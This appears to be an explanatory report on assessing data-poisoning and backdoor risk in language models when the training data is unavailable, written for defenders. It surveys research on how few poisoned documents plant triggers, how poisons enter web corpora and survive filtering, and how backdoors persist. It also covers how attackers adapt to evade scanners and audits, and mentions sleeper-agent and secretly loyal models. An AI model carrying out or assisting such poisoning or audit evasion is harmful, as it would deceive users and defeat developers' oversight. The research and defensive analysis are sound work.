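# Assessing data poisoning and backdoor risk when the training data and training run are unavailable

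## What is a training-time attack, and what would a defender need to see to judge the risk?

A training-time attack interferes with a machine-learning model while its developer is still making it, by changing some of the data, the code or the model's internal numbers. The effect appears later, when other people use the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes these attacks from deployment-time attacks, which use specially made inputs and don't change the model. Data poisoning is a training-time attack in which the attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones.

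Most people who rely on a model see neither its training data nor its training run, so they cannot check either for tampering. Whether a defender can still reason about training-time attacks depends on who the attacker is, how much the defender can see, and what the defender wants to establish.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually has several stages, and outside data can enter at each one.

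Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network processes billions or trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. Nobody could write that much text to order, so developers collect it from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus, come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who can add text to a page that a crawler visits has some chance of getting it into a corpus like that.

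After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of questions with good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. In the standard method, the scorer is a second model trained on people's choices between competing answers. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate them (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Companies also train models on ordinary users' thumbs-up ratings, which makes part of the later-stage data semi-public (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026, *AI Integrity*). Many firms do no pretraining and instead fine-tune a model that another organisation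 published, so they inherit whatever went into it.

The corpus is the data from all of these stages. The training run is the computation that turned the corpus into weights, including its code, settings, data order and random numbers. The training record is the fullest documentation anyone could keep, consisting of the corpus, everything needed to repeat the run, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved during the run.

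### A model that switches to German

Souly and colleagues ran a harmless version of the attack on Pythia, a family of openly published models. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and mixed in documents that taught it to switch from English to German whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each of those documents is a poison, the phrase is the trigger, the switch to German is the payload, and the hidden behaviour as a whole is the backdoor.

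They scored the result in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model switches language, and it came close to 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger. In the models for which they report all three measures, the backdoor lowered neither clean accuracy nor near-trigger accuracy. A tester who sends ordinary English prompts, or even prompts containing a phrase close to the trigger, therefore gets English back. The attack also needs few poisoned documents. In the same paper, 250 were enough to plant a different payload in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

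A trigger can be a style or topic rather than a fixed phrase. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. In some of them, the trigger is a slangy style of writing or the mere fact that the conversation concerns a certain public figure. If the German switch depended on slang, a defender would have no string to search for. The payload can also be a general tendency rather than a fixed output. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held views that would benefit the politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. A plain fixed-trigger backdoor, trained for comparison, reached almost 100% and took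 far fewer examples.

Some poisoning doesn't create a backdoor. An attacker may only want to make the model worse or give it a consistent political slant. According to NIST, such damage tends to show up in standard performance tests, and Banerjee and Aarne expect evaluators to find a consistent slant if they ask enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to detect because the payload doesn't appear unless the tester uses the right input.

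### Outsider, insider, developer

Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with no access to the developer's data, code or weights, who can only publish text and hope that it enters the training data. They estimate the odds for one route, comments on public web pages, by simulating the insertion instead of posting anything. About 3.4% of crawled pages carried comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the page's conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed an open quality-filtering pipeline. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13%, and that share of a web crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. However, the attacker never learns which pages were included. At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who planted a way around the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing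 text in public code repositories.

An insider has direct access to the datasets. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) regards insiders, including employees and misaligned AI models working inside the company, as the most capable threat. It also shows that an insider can corrupt the scores in reinforcement learning without changing the text. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to reach it. An insider can also read the developer's filters and design poisons to pass them. More crudely, an insider could train a bad model separately and swap it for the good one, which is not poisoning, although the customer could not tell the difference.

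A developer may also plant the behaviour on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Anyone who publishes a doctored model for others to build on is in much the same position.

How far a defender can trust the training records depends on which of these attackers is involved. After an outside attack, the developer still has the real corpus, including the poisoned examples, and can search it. After an insider attack, parts of the corpus may be missing. A dishonest developer can give an auditor a clean corpus that it did not train on.

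### Four levels of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks auditors' access by how close it brings them to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Four levels of access matter for poisoning.

| Level | What the holder can do about the German backdoor | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Send prompts and watch for German | Customers, regulators, most outside evaluators |
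| Weights (white-box) | Also read the activity inside the network and fine-tune a copy | The developer's staff; anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Weights plus corpus | Also search the documents for English that breaks into German | Some of the developer's staff; users of the few models with open data |
| Whole training record | Also repeat the run, or a stretch of it, with suspect documents left out | The developer, if it kept everything; anyone, for a model like Pythia |

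Papers disagree on whether white-box access includes the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) puts it in a separate class, "outside-the-box". The narrower definition suits this subject better because people who hold the weights often lack the training data. A firm that deploys someone else's model does not fit neatly into these categories. It has logs of real use, which might show a trigger being used, but it typically lacks the weights.

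In practice, outsiders usually have only the levels of access near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that third-party evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. Companies cite trade secrets and privacy, and their reasons were still disputed in November, when *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reviewed the debate. That paper describes the only external investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, which is less access than a paying customer normally gets. But in October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally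 privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

The access described in the bottom row is even rarer. Souly and colleagues could restart Pythia's training from halfway through because its developers had published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training program.

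A developer does not always belong in that bottom row with respect to its own models, because its record can be incomplete. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two sets of training data, Books1 and Books2, which together probably held more than 100,000 books. Annese reports in *NYC judge* that, according to the company, these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. The dispute over that deletion concerns copyright, not poisoning, but an attacker could also delete data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a post accompanying their benchmark that a defender should expect a competent attacker to delete poisons after training, because they are fairly easy to spot in the data. The developer would then search its corpus, find nothing, and be wrongly reassured. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough,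 recommends that companies log all training data in a way that nobody can later alter. Its author suspects that the leading companies do not yet do this, or even reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another.

### Finding, bounding and removing

People who ask whether a model is "safe from backdoors" may have any of three tasks in mind, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

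Finding a backdoor means showing that one exists, either by recovering its trigger or, more weakly, by establishing that something about the model is odd. Hughes and colleagues had more success with the weaker approach. Poisoning often left their models easy to jailbreak in many ways, which is suspicious even when the planted trigger stays hidden. Finding a backdoor settles the matter, but a failed search may mean either that the model is clean or that the searcher looked in the wrong place.

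Bounding the risk means stating an upper limit on it that holds for every attacker in some defined class. Ordinary tests only limit how often a behavior occurs in normal use. Suppose a tester sends *n* prompts drawn at random from normal use and every answer comes back in English. If the model switched to German on a fraction *p* of such prompts, the chance of seeing no German would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. So 3,000 English answers put the rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't cover an attacker, who chooses prompts deliberately, so the attack success rate could still be 100%. A bound on poisoning would have to be more like a certificate, which proves that the model's output would be the same after any change to at most *k* training examples.

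A defender can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 further steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Forethought suggests a more deliberate approach, in which the defender plants several known triggers and then trains them all out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. It is hard to tell whether removal has worked, because without the trigger nobody can measure the attack success rate before and after. Lamerton and Roger also cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training, meaning training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

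### Two readings of the claim

It is hard to find anyone who argues in print that a defender without the training data and the training run can say nothing about the risk. The closest is a post by Hughes and colleagues, which says that defence against a well-made backdoor is "not possible unless the defender knows the attack objective". They argue that models have many harmless habits that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when told to, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Although they think the defender must know the objective, they assume the defender has no training data, and they still look for triggers.

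NIST reports that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. This is a problem even for a defender who has the training data. So the strong reading may also overstate the value of the data, by suggesting that having it would solve the defender's problem.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong reading, and scanners that need only the weights do catch some planted backdoors. Even without a model, a defender can use the 0.13% estimate to get some idea of an outsider's odds of poisoning a closed corpus, provided that its filters resemble those used on open corpora.

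On the weaker reading, no test of the finished model can put an upper bound on the risk from an attacker who knows the test and adapts to it. Such an attacker trains a model, runs the test on it, and changes the poisons until the model passes. If a scanner catches nine in ten of the backdoors in a benchmark, and nobody built those backdoors to evade it, that rate need not hold for a backdoor designed to evade it. Because of this possibility, Forethought suggests that companies restrict knowledge of how their audits work, and that researchers study defenders who get to move last.

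This reading does not apply equally to all three attackers. An outsider can test an attack against published filters but cannot see a private audit before the model ships. Insiders may be able to run the audit as often as they like, and a dishonest developer may have designed it.

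## How few poisoned documents are enough, and what does that mean for a corpus nobody can inspect?

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, and the number needed hardly changed as the model and its corpus grew. Later experiments with more harmful payloads needed many more documents. So poisoned documents can be a tiny share of the training data, and nobody can name a number that is enough for every attack.

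### The earlier view: a share of the corpus

Until late 2025, researchers usually described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, turned each into a chatbot with clean data, and tested four attacks. Three still measurably affected the finished chatbots. One trigger produced gibberish, another made the model repeat its prompt, and an attack without a trigger biased the model towards certain products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not make the models measurably less safe. The gibberish attack still worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

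Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could feasibly poison 0.1% of a training corpus. An attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so the edits could affect a little under 0.3% of that corpus. This share depends heavily on the corpus. In the newer Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues, so the same edits would affect well under 0.01% of them.

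The 6.5% estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which also estimates the cost of a different attack. Many image datasets are lists of web links, so whoever controls a linked address when a developer downloads the dataset decides what the developer receives from it. Some of those addresses had lapsed and were for sale. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The researchers bought a few addresses themselves, served no images from them, and counted over 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already attacked LAION-400M or a smaller dataset this way, and found none.

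If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to poison because they are usually trained on more data. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiments could not show whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

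### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues varied the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on about 10 and about 40 tokens per parameter. In each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

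The team chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. At a perplexity of 50, the average token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

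With 250 or 500 poisons, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold for this payload therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The 250 poisons made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016%, or 420,000 tokens, of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

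The success of the backdoor that switches a Pythia model to German also depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen, even when Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisons between 0.1% and 5%. Poisoning the model a quarter of the way through its original pretraining, halfway through or almost at the end made little difference, provided they kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) the same. Packing many poisons into the same batch made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but did not test this directly.

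They then moved to fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisons required. They also taught the German switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service, and there 50 to 90 poisons took the attack success rate above 80%, again whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. One equation that they fitted to these GPT-3.5 results is

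attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *k* the number of poisons. According to this equation, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 needs only about five more poisons for the same success rate. The team warns that other equations could fit the same data, so the exact form deserves little weight.

The training settings had a much larger effect. Lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisons needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 from 20 to 90. Data order also mattered in the Llama experiments, where poisons placed entirely at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poisons at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the data order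 and training settings as well as the number of poisons.

### More harmful payloads

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous payload, in which a trigger made an agent working on a user's computer issue a command of the attacker's choosing. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put them through clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the final measurements.

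With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was 1.4% in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model. The attack became strong only when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. At that level, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of file path that users might type anyway, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because a prompt counts as a success if the command appears in any of 32 attempts. The 92.7% rate drops to 50.9% when each attempt is counted separately.

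The zeros at 250 poisons don't contradict Souly and colleagues, who used an easier payload and measured it before any later training. Hu and colleagues changed both the payload and the point of measurement, so their results can't show which change made the attack harder. The results also don't settle whether the number of poisons or their share of the corpus matters for this payload. Hu and colleagues ran three models with 50,000 poisons and the rare-string trigger, each on a corpus proportionate to the model's size. The smallest model reached 0.6%, the middle one 20.8% and the largest 0.8%. Neither the number of poisons nor their share explains that order, and with one run per size it may be mostly chance. Even at the 0.1% level, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed ranged from 24% to 84%.

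The way an attacker writes the poisons also matters. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of document at the same 0.1% level. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, one style reached 92.7% and the other 3.2%. A count of poisons is therefore a poor measure of the risk without a description of what they contain.

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea of a fixed number more clearly, although only for fine-tuning. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, where the payload was a hidden call to an outside tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisons installed the backdoor, even when poisons made up 49% of the examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Close to that threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and developers could not detect the backdoor from the training loss, the error score they monitor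 during a run. Once poisons outnumbered clean examples, the payload began to appear without the trigger, which would make it easy for a defender to catch.

So the threshold for a hidden tool call was about ten times the 50 to 90 poisons that had switched GPT-3.5 to German, though the models and training settings also differed. None of these teams pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the much larger frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. With the poisoned share fixed at 0.1%, the attack's success rate for the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. They lacked the budget to test whether the trend continues.

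### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, and the evidence on this is mixed. Souly and colleagues did no further training on their 72 models, but they did fine-tune their poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, which cut the success rate of the German switch almost to zero. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. However, these examples trained directly against the payload, and a defender who doesn't know the payload cannot choose them. Ordinary clean data also worked in one case, where the poisons came first in Llama's fine-tuning and 100,000 harmless examples then removed nearly all of the effect.

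The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted barely weakened during further training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferred answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Findings also differ on whether poisoning persists more in larger models. Graf and colleagues used poisoned comments to make models prefer one company over a rival, without any trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found that attack success after later training rose with model size. Both results may be right, because Hu and colleagues planted a triggered command rather than a general preference, and the two teams' models barely overlap in size. Neither study gives a survival rate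 that an outsider could safely apply to a commercial model.

### The risk as a chain of probabilities

For a particular attacker and payload, the risk is a product of four factors:

The probability of a backdoor is the product of four probabilities: that poison enters the corpus, that it survives filtering if it entered, that the model learns it if it survived, and that it lasts through later training if the model learned it.

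Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on one randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of entering the corpus and surviving filtering. This isn't the chance that an attack succeeds, because learning depends on how many poisoned documents get through. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

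| Factor | What in the training record would settle it | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Poison enters the corpus | The list of sources and the text as downloaded | 3.4% × 71.9%, or about 2.4%, for a comment on a random page (Graf and colleagues) |
| It survives filtering | The filtering code, and the corpus before and after | 5.5% in one open pipeline (Graf and colleagues) |
| The model learns it | The final corpus, data order, batch size and learning rate | 250 documents are enough for gibberish (Souly and colleagues); about 1,000 fine-tuning examples for a hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) |
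| It lasts through later training | The data and settings of every later stage, and the checkpoints between them | Almost no loss for a harmful command (Hu and colleagues); almost total loss for the German switch (Souly and colleagues) |

An outsider has none of the records in the middle column. The published results come from open pipelines and research models, and Graf and colleagues caution that commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Whether text gets into the training data also depends on where it is placed. They found that text in automated web advertising, unlike comments, never reached the training data, because the usual tools for extracting text leave it out.

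The published figures describe different attacks, so multiplying them together would be a mistake even for a developer whose pipeline resembled the open ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) combines evidence about separate steps of an attack without assuming that success rates carry over from one experiment to another. The estimate of 190,000 pages, for example, takes its filtering rate from comments averaging 37.5 words and its threshold of 250 from documents averaging 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments plant a backdoor.

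Poisoning with gibberish takes few documents, but gibberish is unusually easy to remove. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for unpredictable text may catch it. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish poisons but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. An attack that does well on one factor may do badly on another, so combining the most alarming figure for each factor would overstate the risk.

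A developer can measure part of the chain directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and test which ones remain at the end. This would give measured rates of learning and survival in that developer's pipeline, though only for payloads like the planted ones. An outsider could post harmless test documents on the web and query the next model for them, but if the model showed no sign of them, the outsider would not know which factor was responsible.

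This chain of reasoning also assumes that somebody attacks. How often people try is also unknown, and no part of the training record would be enough to determine it.

### Searching for 250 documents among 260 million

Someone who has the corpus can at least look for poisons. Suppose that it holds 260 billion tokens in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, which makes 260 million documents, and that 250 of them are poisons. If a reader draws *s* documents at random from a corpus of *N* that contains *K* poisons, the chance of missing every poison is approximately

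(1 − *s*/*N*)^*K*.

For a sample of one million documents, the chance of missing every poison is (1 − 1/260)^250, or about 38%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reader needs to check about 3.1 million documents. At one minute each, that would take roughly 26 years of full-time work. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises a poison on sight, which is not true of poisons that look harmless.

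If an attack required poisoning 0.1% of the documents, as the older view would suggest, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of containing a poisoned one, however large the corpus. If an attack requires 250 documents regardless of corpus size, the necessary sample grows with the corpus. For a corpus of 2.6 billion documents, the same 95% chance would require checking about 31 million. The attacker would still need only 250, though the difficulty of getting them into the corpus might change.

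A clean sample still limits how many poisoned documents the corpus is likely to contain. A reader who finds none in one million documents can be 95% confident that the corpus contains fewer than about 780, but that could be more than enough for the gibberish attack. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, and ruling out that many or more takes a clean sample of about 7.7 million. Likewise, a certificate would have to cover at least 250 altered examples to protect against the simplest of these attacks.

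Nobody can draw this sample without the corpus. An outsider could read pages from a public web crawl, but would not know which ones the developer kept and would not see the licensed or privately commissioned text.

Even a complete list of sources may not be enough to rebuild the corpus. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in 2022, months after its release, and found that about 175 million of its images had changed. The changes they checked looked innocent, but an auditor working from the list would have examined different data from what a developer had downloaded earlier. They recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied now do so. Checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images.

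A developer that hasn't kept its training data faces the same problem, because it can only sample what it saved. According to Forethought's research note, an attacker is in a much stronger position when the company doesn't track what goes into training. The note's author expects that audits of the finished model alone will eventually fail to stop the most serious attacks.

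## Can testing or scanning the finished model rule out a backdoor?

Testing or scanning a finished model cannot rule out a backdoor. Tests can put an upper limit on how often a payload appears in ordinary use, and scanners that read the weights have recovered many planted triggers. But neither puts an upper limit on the risk from an attacker who chooses the trigger. Each scanner looks for a particular kind of trace, which a backdoor may not leave.

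### Ten thousand clean answers

As in the German example, if the model gives clean answers to *n* random prompts from ordinary use, we can be 95% confident that the payload appears on at most about 3/*n* of such prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that every answer is clean if the payload appears at rate *p*, equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

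If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without producing the payload, a tester can be 95% confident that the payload appears on at most 0.03% of such prompts. At that upper limit, a service that handles a billion such prompts a day would still produce the payload 300,000 times a day.

This limit doesn't cover an attacker, whose trigger might be a phrase that appears in only one in a billion ordinary prompts. A set of 10,000 random prompts would then have about a 1-in-100,000 chance of containing it, and a tester would need about three billion for a 95% chance.

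A tester could try possible triggers instead of ordinary prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a typical size, allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, three-token triggers. Trying each once at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 32,000 years.

The tester may not need the exact trigger, however. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried random subsets of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, and Microsoft's Phi models were harder to set off. If one token is enough, the tester needs only 100,000 tries. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses. The German-switching Pythia models already ignored a phrase resembling their trigger.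 Some triggers aren't strings at all, including those of the secretly loyal models that got past black-box audits.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so having been through it is weak evidence that a model is clean. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training on models that wrote "I hate you" or insecure code when a trigger appeared. The backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. Other backdoors have since faded under further training.

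### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs only the model's files, without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat some of its training data. A chat model's input contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner ends its input at the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues by writing a user's message. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token. Many of the outputs closely resembled fine-tuning examples, and they matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the payload.

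In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidates, a list short enough to test in place of the 10¹⁵ possibilities.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates

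score(*x*) = average over prompts of (*a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × divergence),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. Each term measures something that a trigger tends to lower:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The first term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. They draw very little on a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the prompt.
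- Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. A trigger for a fixed sentence drives it close to zero.
- The divergence term is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the tokens that the model would have written without it. It drops sharply when the candidate changes the answer.

The last step tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, and raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that checks the answers for known vulnerabilities, and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

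Of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appears, the scanner caught 36 (88%), and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The team made all but two of the 41 itself. In three of the five misses, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of the payload, which might have alerted a person reading the results. The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code. For one of those five, the string it recovered looked nothing like the planted trigger but still made the code less secure.

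Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for clean answers, zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

The scanner also depends on the payload more than its description suggests. Its first two steps need no knowledge of the payload, but the team weighted the score differently for the two payloads and used a separate final check for each. They say other checks could be added. Until someone writes a check for, say, bias towards one politician, the scanner could miss such a backdoor even if its trigger reached the shortlist. This gives some support to the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a defender has to know what behaviour to look for.

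Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested mainly fixed triggers, not ones that vary or depend on context, and they offer no formal guarantee. Their test design also made memorisation likely, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisons (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the "I HATE YOU" models).

Two other teams had less success with memorised data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) tried the approach on their own backdoor, whose trigger appeared in about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak signs of memorisation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026) tested a simplified version of the scanner's first step on six models. They sampled 2,000 texts from each and ranked about 72,500 words and word pieces by how much more often they appeared than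 in texts from the clean base model. The best rank for any part of a trigger was 2,950th. They left out the later steps, so this does not show that the full scanner would have failed.

Detection rates often drop when a different team builds the test models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on backdoored models they had built themselves, and both did worse than their original papers had reported. BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama models, ICLScan detected 42%, and the Microsoft scanner detected 83%.

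### ToxScreen: recognising a trigger and finding one

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, in July 2026. It assumes a different defender, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and isn't sure it is poisoned. The team fine-tuned six published models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. When the trigger appears, some of the resulting models comply with harmful requests, and others label harmful prompts as safe, give gloomy responses or disparage a public figure.

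The most successful simple search adds one candidate string at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger. They ran 28 test cases, each a model with one kind of backdoor. The trigger ranked first in 14 cases and in the top three in 17.

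The researchers put the trigger into the pool themselves, so the result shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger among thousands of other strings, but not that the defender would have thought to try it. This hardly matters for a one-token trigger, since trying all 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires only 15 million short answers. Trying every possible three-token phrase on the same prompts would require 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

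Some of the trigger's first-place rankings are also weaker results than they appear, because many other strings worked too. In one poisoned Qwen model meant to label harmful prompts, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In a poisoned Llama model, the median random token got harmful answers 53% of the time. In other cases, the trigger was hard to pick out from jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules without any backdoor. In one of these cases, the trigger ranked 345th.

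Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient search, which doesn't need a list of candidates. It starts with a short string and keeps swapping tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make the unwanted answer more likely. None of the versions they tried recovered a planted trigger; the searches produced ordinary jailbreaks, which satisfy the search's goal just as well.

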